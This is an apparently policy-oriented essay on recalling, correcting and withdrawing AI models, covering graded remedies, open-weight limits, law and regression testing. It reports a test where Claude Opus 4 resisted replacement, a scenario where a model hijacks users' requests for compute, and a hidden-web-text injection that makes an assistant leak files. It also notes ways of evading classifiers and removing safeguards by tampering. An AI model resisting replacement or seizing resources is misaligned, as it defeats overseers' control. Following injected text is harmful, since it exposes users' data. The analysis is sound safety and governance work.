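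On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that complying with such a request is hardly voluntary when a company has just seen a competitor lose its best models. Kessler came close to agreeing at the July hearing, when he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

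The government can reply that it has used the power against only one developer, that it withdrew the controls within three weeks, and that no rule requires anyone to seek approval. These are fair points about the law, but they are less convincing about what companies will do, because a developer would be taking a large risk by releasing a powerful new model over the administration's objection. The administration reportedly finished its framework for voluntary testing in early August but kept it secret, so outsiders can't see what standard a model has to meet.

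Some critics suspect that the government was retaliating against Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge struck down that blacklisting in August as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights. The ruling makes the suspicion reasonable, but it concerned a different decision by a different department. OpenAI also had to limit its launch of GPT-5.6 despite having no such feud with the government, which counts against retaliation as the only motive.

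The two explanations aren't mutually exclusive, however, and a system without published standards allows for both. In a September interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), the Commerce Secretary said the administration now trusted Anthropic. "They've done what we asked," he said. "They're back on the right side."

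## Withdrawing or correcting a hosted model

Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order by switching off both models for everyone. Most faults warrant a milder response. The developer of a hosted model can change the model's instructions, filter its answers, remove a tool, block some users, retrain the model or return to an earlier version, and can combine these measures.

### The deployment corrections framework

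The idea of graded remedies comes largely from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Its list covers restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. Much of this list comes from earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues, and the report's procedure comes from how companies respond to cyberattacks.

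Under the framework, a developer decides in advance which events will trigger action and who may order it, then monitors the model. When one of these events occurs, the developer first contains the harm, for example by closing the account of someone who is designing a pathogen. Removing the cause may take much longer. Afterwards, the developer restores service and works out why its earlier checks missed the problem.

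One of the report's invented scenarios shows why someone needs authority to act at night. Between 1 and 2 a.m., a model starts answering about 15% of requests with unrelated text. This exceeds a preset limit of 3%, so the system automatically cuts off everyone except a few essential customers, who keep getting bad answers. By 5 a.m. the staff suspect a hack. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the night team shuts the model down without waiting for permission. The cause turns out to be the model itself, which had hijacked other users' requests to get more computing power. Cutting off all but trusted customers therefore helps against misuse, but it doesn't protect those customers if the model is at fault.

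*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes these corrections as one layer of a wider defence and states that they depend on preset thresholds and continuous logging. The AI Kill Switch Act would make part of the 2023 list compulsory for large developers. The list leaves out changing the system prompt, which was OpenAI's first response to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

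The remedies below run roughly from lightest to heaviest. The times are estimates for a developer that has prepared.

| Remedy | Time needed | Faults it suits |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Minutes to hours | Bad habits in ordinary conversation |
| Stricter or new classifier | Minutes for a new threshold, days or weeks for a new classifier | Jailbreaks and recognisably dangerous requests |
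| Disabled tool or capability | Minutes to hours | Agents that destroy or leak things |
| Limits on users or countries | Minutes to a day | Misuse by identifiable people, or a breach of one country's law |
| Fine-tuning | Days to weeks | Bad behaviour across many kinds of request |
| Unlearning | Weeks | Dangerous knowledge in a narrow field |
| Rollback | Hours to a day | Faults that arrived with an update |
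| Suspension | Minutes to hours | Severe danger with no reliable fix yet |
| Retirement | Hours in an emergency, otherwise weeks or months | Faults that nobody can repair at a reasonable cost |

### Fixes that leave the weights alone

A change to the system prompt can take effect almost at once, but the model doesn't always follow instructions, and a long conversation or a jailbreak can override them. The change may also miss many users, because companies that call the model through the API usually write their own system prompts, which an edit to the developer's chatbot prompt doesn't affect.

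A stricter safety classifier also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. At the current threshold, the classifier stops 90 of them and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, or about 10,000. A stricter threshold stops 98 but wrongly blocks 1%, or about 100,000. The change stops eight more dangerous requests a day and blocks about 90,000 more harmless ones. This may be worthwhile if the classifier screens for help with biological weapons, but it is hardly justified if the classifier screens for rude jokes.

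Attackers can get past a classifier by disguising a request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. Classifiers are also of little use against faults that look like good answers, such as a confident recommendation of the wrong dose.

Disabling a tool is often the best quick fix for an agent. An agent that cannot delete files won't delete the wrong ones, even if it badly misunderstands its instructions. But every user loses the feature, and the model's developer can disable only the tools it runs itself. If a product company has connected its own web browser to the model, that company has to disconnect the browser itself.

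O'Brien and colleagues also list milder restrictions, such as reducing how much text a model can process at once or stopping it from setting itself new goals. In another of their scenarios, a company raises customers' hourly request limit, and people use the extra capacity to run agents that try to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit but exempts customers such as emergency services. This slows the attackers without stopping them, so it helps when the harm requires many requests. It would not prevent someone from getting a dangerous recipe, which can take a single answer.

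Developers can also block individual accounts or whole countries, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023. Blocking by internet address stops most ordinary users, but anyone can get around it with a virtual private network, which disguises where traffic comes from. Limits by nationality are even harder to enforce, as Anthropic found in June. Developers can instead use an allowlist, which keeps the service running only for approved customers. An allowlist fails if attackers can take over an approved account, so in a third scenario the company shuts out even its trusted customers.

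### Fixes that change the weights

Fine-tuning a model on examples of good behaviour can correct a problem like sycophancy more thoroughly than a system prompt, and the correction reaches API customers too, once they move to the new weights. But fine-tuning usually trains the model to avoid a dangerous answer without removing the underlying knowledge, so a jailbreak may still elicit the answer. Each snapshot has its own weights, so a developer with five snapshots in use would have to repair and test all five or move customers to a repaired one.

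Unlearning is an attempt to remove the knowledge itself. The developer collects texts the model should forget, such as papers on making a virus more infectious, and texts it should remember, such as ordinary biology. The developer then trains the model to do badly on the first set without changing its answers on the second. The two sets overlap in practice, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker need much of the same biology.

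The knowledge may also remain in the model in a suppressed form, and a little further training can restore some of it. This matters less for a hosted model, because outsiders can retrain it only if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service. The developer could withdraw that service for the affected model. It would also have to consider web search, since the model could use it to look up facts that had been removed.

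A rollback is quicker than retraining, and the developer already knows how the old version behaves. But it also restores the old version's faults. If last month's update fixed a jailbreak but made the model sycophantic, undoing the update makes the jailbreak possible again. O'Brien and colleagues suggest also withdrawing earlier versions when nobody knows whether they share the fault. In their night-time scenario, the developer restores an earlier model only after testing it for the same behaviour.

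### Suspension and retirement

A developer can suspend a hosted model by blocking all requests to it while keeping the weights. This works even if nobody understands the fault, but it also stops every harmless use and may send customers to a less careful rival.

Companies find it easiest to suspend a model soon after release. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it produced abusive messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model that invented facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more once other products depend on a model. An outside authority's power to order a suspension is therefore most useful for such models.

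Retirement ends the service for good. The developer may still keep the weights, or it may delete them, which makes the decision irreversible.

Replacing a model may itself be risky. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that in fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and, when it had no other option, misbehaved to avoid it. No deployed model is known to have resisted a recall this way, but a developer withdrawing an agent would still be wise to cut off its access to tools first.

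### Pinned snapshots and other companies' servers

Customers often have good reasons to pin a snapshot. In *Please don't discontinue Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2026), a thread on Google's forum, two developers wrote in July 2026 that newer models did worse on their companies' own tests. One had already tried rewriting the prompts.

Customers pin a model version so that its behaviour won't change, but a safety order to correct that behaviour requires a change. Microsoft, for example, fixes the weights of models in general release on its cloud service and applies only security patches that don't affect the answers. To comply with such an order, a developer could add a classifier around the old snapshot, which leaves the weights fixed but still changes what customers receive, or it could retire the snapshot and move everyone to another version.

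Microsoft lets customers on its standard service choose whether to be upgraded automatically. If they decline, their product stops working when Microsoft retires the model. Customers who have reserved computing capacity must switch to a new model themselves. Microsoft can shift their traffic in 20 to 30 minutes, so in an emergency most of the delay would come from testing the replacement.

One host can keep a model snapshot available much longer than another does. Microsoft retired the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o from its standard service on March 31, 2026, and moved customers to GPT-5.1. OpenAI is keeping that snapshot on its own API until January 14, 2027. Versions that Microsoft's customers have fine-tuned can run until October 2027. An order covering only OpenAI's servers would not affect the copies that Microsoft hosts.

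Some retired models keep running for particular customers. On Amazon Bedrock, requests to a model fail after its final date unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. OpenAI sometimes offers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. These arrangements are sensible when a model is retired only because it is old, but a recall order should explicitly cover them.

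### Products that call the model automatically

Many people use a hosted model without knowing it, through a product that calls it in the background. When the provider withdraws the model, the effect on these users depends largely on the company that runs the product.

- Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned customers of the automation company Make that their workflows would fail unless they chose a new model.
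- Retell AI (2026), which sells AI phone agents, announced that it would move its customers to replacement models automatically.
- Vercel, which resells access to models, rerouted requests for Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro to avoid breaking its customers' apps. A customer who noticed different test results asked on its forum, in *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*, whether the model was genuine.

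Since December 1, 2026, Google has rerouted calls for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which has different prices and rules. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that silent rerouting is worse than a shutdown, because a shutdown produces an obvious error on the first day. With rerouting, most requests still succeed, but on a model the customer hasn't tested, and those that use unsupported settings fail.

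This argument is strong for ordinary upgrades but weaker for a recall, where the old model is dangerous and moving people quickly matters more. Firerun points out, for example, that an installed phone app keeps requesting the old model until the user updates the app. Shutting down the model would break the app for all these users, whereas rerouting their requests might move them to a safe version the same day. The developer should still announce the change and label each answer with the model that produced it.

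For critical services, O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on a fallback in advance and writing it into the contract. The fallback might be an earlier model, ordinary software or a human operator. An earlier model from the same developer is the easiest to arrange, but it may share the fault or be withdrawn under the same order. A hospital would be safer with a different supplier or a manual procedure that its staff have practised.

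### GPT-4o's removal and return

OpenAI learned how much people can depend on one version when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It removed GPT-4o and several other models from each ChatGPT account when that account received GPT-5. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that there was "no deprecation period at all". Users' existing GPT-4o conversations then opened in GPT-5.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman soon promised to bring the model back for paying users. By August 12 it was available to all of them by default, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

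On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that newer models now offered more of the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users.

Other customers had longer to move off GPT-4o. Businesses and universities could use it in their custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. API customers using the "chatgpt-4o-latest" version had about three months to switch, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. OpenAI has since given ChatGPT users more warning in some cases. Its *Model release notes* list 90 days for o3 and 30 days for GPT-4.5.

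OpenAI could reverse its decision in August because it was retiring an old product rather than removing a dangerous one. An authority that had found a serious defect couldn't restore the model just because users missed it. For emotionally dependent users, the attachment may even be part of the harm. But sudden removal could also hurt them, so a plan for withdrawing a chatbot that people confide in should let users keep their conversations and tell them where to find human help.

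### Notice periods and preserved weights

Ordinary retirement policies affect recalls by setting customers' expectations and determining which earlier versions remain available for a rollback. The notice periods in these policies vary widely.

| Service | Notice before retirement | Requests after that date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | At least 6 months, 3 for specialised variants, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | Fail |
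| Anthropic API | At least 60 days | Fail |
| Microsoft Foundry | At least 60 days, 30 for previews | Move to a replacement on the standard service, unless the customer has refused upgrades |
| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Fail, apart from private arrangements |
| Google Gemini API | From none to more than three months in 2026 | Fail or go to a successor |

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* set the minimum notice for retiring a model at six months, with a footnote qualifying the figure, while the current version sets it at 60 days. OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026, that it would shut down its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on January 14, which looks like half the notice OpenAI's policy requires for generally available models.

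Google's users have had the least certainty. On September 18, Google said its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice. On November 2, it gave 29 days' notice that it would reroute requests for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements. Google will start rerouting requests for Gemini 4 Argon on December 15, nine weeks after releasing it on October 13.

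These notice periods would be too long for a dangerous defect, so some companies reserve the right to move faster. OpenAI's policy has an exception for safety and compliance, and Microsoft can order an emergency retirement for compliance or security problems. AWS applies OpenAI's exception to GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock, which removes one of the differences between hosts. O'Brien and colleagues recommended such terms in 2023, along with exceptions to uptime guarantees, so that a developer wouldn't feel pressure to restore a dangerous model too soon.

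A developer can roll back only to a version it still has. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It did not promise to keep the models running, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, which includes an interview with the model, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

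Stored weights also let investigators reproduce a fault after the service has ended. The essay *On model weight preservation* objects that keeping the weights of a truly dangerous model could be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI might copy them elsewhere. This seems right in extreme cases, but deletion is a poor default. An authority could require an encrypted copy to be kept offline, and order deletion only if even that was too risky.

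### An illustrative plan, hour by hour

Suppose an assistant can browse the web and send email. A week after an update, researchers find that hidden text on a web page can make it send a user's private files to a stranger. An authority orders the developer to stop the leaks within six hours and to keep web access off until a repair passes agreed tests. The model runs on the developer's servers and on those of one cloud company. Some customers have pinned an older snapshot, and a hospital uses the assistant to look up drug interactions.

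| Hours after the order | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | The duty manager, who may act alone, confirms the fault on a test account and saves the weights and logs. |
| 1 | The developer turns off browsing and email for every version on its own servers, including the pinned snapshot. Ordinary chat continues. |
| 1 to 2 | Staff phone the hospital, whose pharmacists switch to their usual drug database. Other customers get an email. |
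| 3 | The cloud company turns off the same tools, as its contract requires. |
| 4 | Testers repeat the attack on every version at both hosts. It still works in one customer's product, which has its own browser and email tools. |
| 5 | The developer suspends that customer until it disconnects the tools. |
| 6 | The developer sends the authority its test results. |
| 11 | Engineers try a rollback. The previous version resists this attack but falls for an older one, so they reject it. |
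| 24 to 72 | Engineers fine-tune the model on pages with hidden instructions and train a classifier to spot private files in outgoing messages. |
| 72 to 96 | Outside testers attack the repaired version. Pinned customers try it on their own work. |
| 97 | The authority accepts the results, and 1% of users get browsing and email back. |
| 121 | With no new leaks, the developer restores both tools for everyone on the repaired version. The old snapshot stays without them and retires after 60 days. |

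The leak can happen only if there is a way to send data out, so the developer closes that route instead of suspending the whole model, which protects users while they keep chatting. If the testers had found dozens of products with their own browser and email tools, a full suspension at hour 5 would have been safer. The developer found even one such product only because it knew what that customer had built, and developers often don't know what the companies that call their models have built.

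During the repair, other staff search the saved logs for files that have already gone out and tell the people affected. If the repaired version fails its tests at hour 96, browsing and email stay off while the engineers try again.

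## Limits of recall once weights have been downloaded

OpenAI took about a day to roll back its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, but it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts the two releases and notes that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from the hosting site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

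A downloaded model is a set of files, and every copy works as well as the original. It runs without an internet connection, so the developer can't switch it off or tell that someone is using it. The user can compress it, merge its weights with another model's or train it further. Each of these changes the files, so a hosting site that searches for exact copies will miss the altered versions. Further training can also remove a model's safeguards. Hugging Face lists thousands of models that people have altered to stop them refusing requests, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

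Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can publish a repaired version, but nobody has to install it. Someone who ignores the recall can also upload the original files again and supply thousands of other people, whereas a car owner who ignores a recall keeps just one faulty car. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that there is no way to roll back all existing copies.

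The size of the most capable models limits who can run them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model takes more memory still. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the misuse risk from such models is therefore concentrated among well-resourced actors. Most other people have to use a copy that a hosting company runs, and an authority can find that company.

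### What survived two removals

Runway released the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with funding from Stability AI. Researchers had found images of child sexual abuse in its training data, and criminals were using the model to make more. At the end of August 2024, the model disappeared from Hugging Face, where people had downloaded it over 6 million times in the previous month. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that Hugging Face denied removing it and that Runway did not answer questions. Another site, Civitai, still offered the model and hundreds of models derived from it.

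By early September a community account had put the same model back on Hugging Face. In the site's forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user asked about the missing original and another recommended the replacement. Hugging Face showed 3.77 million downloads for the replacement at one point and 2.36 million later. The site's counts normally cover about a month, so this one copy had at some stage regained around 60% of the original's downloads. Automated systems often fetch the same model repeatedly, so the number of people downloading it is much smaller. The hosting company DeepInfra also kept offering the model to its customers.

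Deleting a model within hours of its release may not stop it from spreading. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic content. 404 Media reported that several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again to Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub.

Neither Runway's nor Microsoft's deletion is known to have followed an official order. Italy's 2025 order against DeepSeek concerned personal data and left the company's weights available to download. An order that named the model files and went to every large hosting site at once would probably have done more than either deletion, but it still wouldn't have affected copies on people's own computers.

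### What an authority can still do

An authority can reduce the use of a downloaded model in several ways. The shares below are rough judgements, because nobody can observe how much people use models on their own machines.

| Measure | Use it might reach | Main gap in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from hosting sites | Most new downloads at first, but no existing copies | How quickly other copies replace the original |
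| Orders to cloud providers | Probably most use of the largest models, and little use of small ones | How much use of each model goes through hosts |
| Ending the licence | Companies that obey it, if the licence allows this at all | How many users would comply |
| Warnings to known users | People who left contact details and want a fix | How many downloaders anyone can identify |
| Action against commercial deployers | Products that companies sell openly | Which products contain the model |

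Cloud providers are the best target for a recall of a very large model. An authority can order them to stop offering the model as a ready-made service, and they can comply within hours. But a customer can rent a machine and load the weights onto it. To stop that, the provider would have to inspect its customers' files, which many businesses would reasonably object to.

Ending the licence is much weaker. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models had permissive licences. The most common one, Apache 2.0, grants copyright permission that is expressly irrevocable. Even a revocable licence may be hard to enforce, because courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. Criminals will ignore the licence anyway, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes licence restrictions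 as "legal articulations only".

Warnings are useful for faults that users don't want. If a model gives wrong drug doses, a clinic that has built software on it will want to know about the repaired version. But a warning about a dangerous ability may do harm, because attackers also learn from it which old version to keep.

Suppose people have 400,000 working copies of a model on the day an authority acts, and would make 50,000 more each month. The authority has the model removed from the main hosting sites, which cuts new copies by 80%. It also orders hosting companies to stop running the model, and contacts businesses and any individuals it can identify. Hosting companies disable 36,000 of their 40,000 copies, other businesses 40,000 of their 80,000, and individuals 14,000 of their 280,000. Suppose also that nobody deletes a copy for any other reason.

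| | Without the recall | With the recall |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on the day of the order | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Existing copies disabled | 0 | 90,000 |
| New copies over the next year | 600,000 | 120,000 |
| Copies in use a year later | 1,000,000 | 430,000 |

The authority could truthfully announce that, after a year, its order had left 57% fewer copies in use than there would have been without it, a difference of 570,000. But 480,000 of those are copies that were never made. The order disabled the other 90,000, which were only 22.5% of the copies people already had, and more copies are in use after the year than when it began.

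Counting copies also understates a recall's effect on ordinary users. If the hosting companies' 40,000 copies handled 60% of all requests, disabling nine-tenths of them would stop 54% of the model's use, at least until customers moved elsewhere. That would be a good result for a model that flatters people into bad decisions, but a poor one for a model that can help design a weapon, since an attacker needs only one of the remaining copies.

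### Copies and derived models in law

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification. An order from the Secretary of Commerce could therefore make a developer stop publishing weights. Under Section 8(d), an order also extends to other models unless it provides otherwise.

| Other model | Does the order cover it automatically? |
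|---|---|
| A version that someone fine-tuned in January | Yes |
| A compressed version that someone makes in April | Yes |
| A separate model, finished in February, that learned mostly from the original's answers | No |
| A separate model, developed from April onwards, that learns mostly from saved answers | Yes |

The Secretary could add the February model to an order by name, but apparently only if it was itself large enough to count as a frontier model. Many models trained on a larger model's answers are small, so this could be a serious gap.

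The order can cover a model without binding everyone who has a copy. It binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors, along with anyone who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation with" them. A hosting site that kept the developer's download page open after receiving notice would probably be bound. A stranger who downloaded the weights in January and runs them at home would not be, because that person isn't acting with the developer. A court would have to decide whether the order binds a site that hosts a stranger's copy.

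A company that independently fine-tunes the weights might itself count as a frontier developer, because the bill adds the computing used in the original training to that used for later changes. The Secretary could then send it a separate order. If courts rejected that reading, section 8(d) would mainly stop the original developer and its partners from selling the same model under another name.

The AI Kill Switch Act, also in the U.S. House of Representatives, does not cover developers that only publish weights. A developer that also earned enough from a hosted version would be covered and would need the technical ability to shut the model down. It could do this on its own servers but not on anyone else's. Read literally, the requirement would be impossible to meet after an open release, though officials would more likely apply it only to the hosted service. When officials update the bill's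 definitions each year, they must consider how developers make weights available, so they could use the update to clarify the requirement's scope or extend the law.

The EU's AI Act doesn't require developers to prepare the usual technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU if they release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemptions don't apply if the model poses systemic risk, so developers of the most capable open-weight models have the same safety duties as developers of hosted ones.

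If the European Commission requested the recall of an open-weight model under Article 93, the developer could do little about existing copies except ask people to delete them. A developer that had removed its own files, contacted the hosting sites and published a warning would have a good defence against a fine, because fines require intent or negligence.

OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* explains that China's rules on public AI services apply whether the model behind a service is open or closed. A Chinese suspension order could shut down such a service while copies of its model kept running abroad. OpenMined adds that China is reportedly considering limits on foreign access to its most capable systems. For open-weight models, those limits would have to apply before release.

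### Building the limits into the model

Since nobody can recall the weights, researchers have tried to make them less dangerous before release. Tamper-resistant training aims to produce safeguards that survive later changes. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Every model complied with harmful requests after at least one kind of tampering, while keeping most of its general ability. Each model's worst score was above 0.74 on a scale where 1 means a fully compliant and convincing harmful answer.

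Filtering the training data has worked better. The developer removes texts about a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns it and an attacker has no hidden knowledge to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without texts on dangerous biology resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words), with no loss of general ability. Developers of biological models already rely on this method. For example, the developers of the genetic model Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

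Filtering training data has limits. Casper and colleagues point out that a model trained without material on a subject can still answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook. They also doubt that filtering can remove knowledge of how to attack computers while keeping knowledge of how to defend them, because the skills overlap so much. Retraining a model for even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so an attacker's main difficulty may be finding suitable texts.

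In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed texts, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring the model's predictions back to the level of an unfiltered model.

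| Model size | After filtering alone | After filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 521 million weights | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
| 1.03 billion weights | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

The improvement with size is encouraging, but the largest of these models is thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3. An attacker also needs little training data, since 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used to train the largest model. Suppression is therefore a promising addition to filtering, but it does not yet justify releasing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

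None of these methods helps with a fault discovered after release. A licence or key that expires would help in principle, because an authority could forbid the developer to renew it. A simple expiry date is easy to defeat, since the user controls the computer and can delete the check. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a stronger design in which some of the model's most important weights serve as the key. Authorised users keep those weights in protected hardware, and the rest of the model works poorly without them. But the paper leaves large language models to future work, along with ways to revoke a key, which a recall would need.

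*Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls a similar scheme promising but early and technically demanding. A reliable key would also change what the developer was releasing. Casper and colleagues don't count models locked to special hardware as open-weight in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently. If an authority can switch the model off remotely, users lose one of the main reasons for downloading it.

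### Is it worth releasing weights that nobody can recall?

Two events in the summer of 2026 supported the case for models that people can run themselves. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight because of a government order that most of them had nothing to do with. In July, after an AI agent broke into its systems, Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to help analyse its logs. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, and SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the company turned to an open-weight model instead.

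If a hospital outside the United States runs a downloaded model on its own machines, no foreign official can cut off its access, and patient records stay in the building. Outside researchers can also examine the weights directly and may find faults that the developer missed or did not disclose. Tse and colleagues say they know of no substantial evidence that open release increases the risk of losing control of a model.

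Once a model's weights have been downloaded, its developer can't recall them or observe their misuse. A flaw in one popular model can spread to hundreds of products whose makers may never install the fix. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of the open-weight developer Z.AI, accept that open-weight models need a larger margin of safety before release because so few controls remain afterwards, which seems right. For a fault such as sycophancy, users can often repair or replace their own copies, so the benefits of openness may well outweigh the lack of a recall, but this is much harder to argue for a model that can help someone cause a pandemic.

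Releasing a model in stages keeps a recall possible for a while. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on October 24, 2026, and published the weights on November 4. During those 11 days, it could have withdrawn the model completely. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company measured the model's ability to write working attacks on software and reduced it before releasing the weights. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days, and Amazon found the bypass in Fable 5 within two days of release, so even a short delay could catch some serious faults, though slower harms, such as emotional dependence, would take months to detect.

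### What recalling a hosted model buys

Open-weight models also limit what an authority can achieve by recalling a hosted model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model on December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

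By Raschka's estimate, an authority that suspended the leading hosted model on the day of its release would gain about three months before anyone could download an equally capable one. The authority would gain about two months if it took a month to find the danger and suspend the model, and almost no time if it took three.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on November 4, scored higher than Fable 5. Even if Fable 5 had been permanently banned in June, a model of that general ability would have been available to download less than five months later. On December 1 Amazon, whose report had prompted Fable 5's suspension, released the weights of its model Ergo, which Raschka places at roughly Fable 5's level. Users can run Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo without the safety classifiers that Anthropic had to strengthen before Fable 5 could return.

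The gap for a particular danger may be longer or shorter than the general gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be further behind at hacking than its score suggests, because Moonshot reduced that ability. But there was no gap for the results in Amazon's report, which an older Kimi model had reproduced in Anthropic's tests. Raschka also compares only public models, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

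The availability of other downloadable models matters only when a recall is meant to keep an ability away from attackers. If a hosted chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine, correcting it protects its users regardless of what other models people can download.

A three-month delay before open-weight models gain a dangerous ability is useful if defenders use the time. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and maintainers can repair 60 a week. In 13 weeks they could repair 780. But they would need the suspended model to find the flaws, so an order that ended public access but let vetted defenders keep using the model would achieve far more than one that shut it down for everyone.

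## Testing an ordered patch for regressions

Repairing a product can introduce a new defect. According to FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), software failures caused 242 of the 3,140 medical device recalls that the agency analysed from 1992 to 1998. In 192 of those 242 cases (79%), the defect came from a change made to the software after its first production and distribution.

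Newer figures are harder to interpret. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues) counted 43,100 recalls, of which 3,715 (9%) had a software cause. Only 283 of these carry a code for a software change, but this doesn't mean that changes have become safer, because another 3,103 carry the code "software design", which is used whether the flaw was there from the start or was introduced by an update. Among devices that use AI, software caused 75 of 162 recalls, and seven of the 75 carry a code for a change.

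*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, which covered changes of every kind, found that each additional approved modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. Manufacturers may modify troublesome devices more often, so the changes didn't necessarily cause the recalls.

The FDA advises developers to analyse how any change affects the whole system, because "a seemingly small local change may have a significant global system impact". It also advises them to then retest the unchanged parts that the change could have damaged. Testers look for regressions, which are things that worked before the update and fail after it. The agency also warns that because software is so easy to change, people think its problems are easy to correct. Hosted AI models are even easier to change, and a deadline set by an authority would make developers more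 tempted to skip tests.

### What a fast release can do

The security company CrowdStrike makes a program that watches computers for attacks. On July 19, 2024, it sent its Windows customers a small file to help the program recognise new attack techniques, and the file made their computers crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) states that the file was released at 04:09 UTC and withdrawn at 05:27, only 78 minutes later. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, including some at hospitals and airlines.

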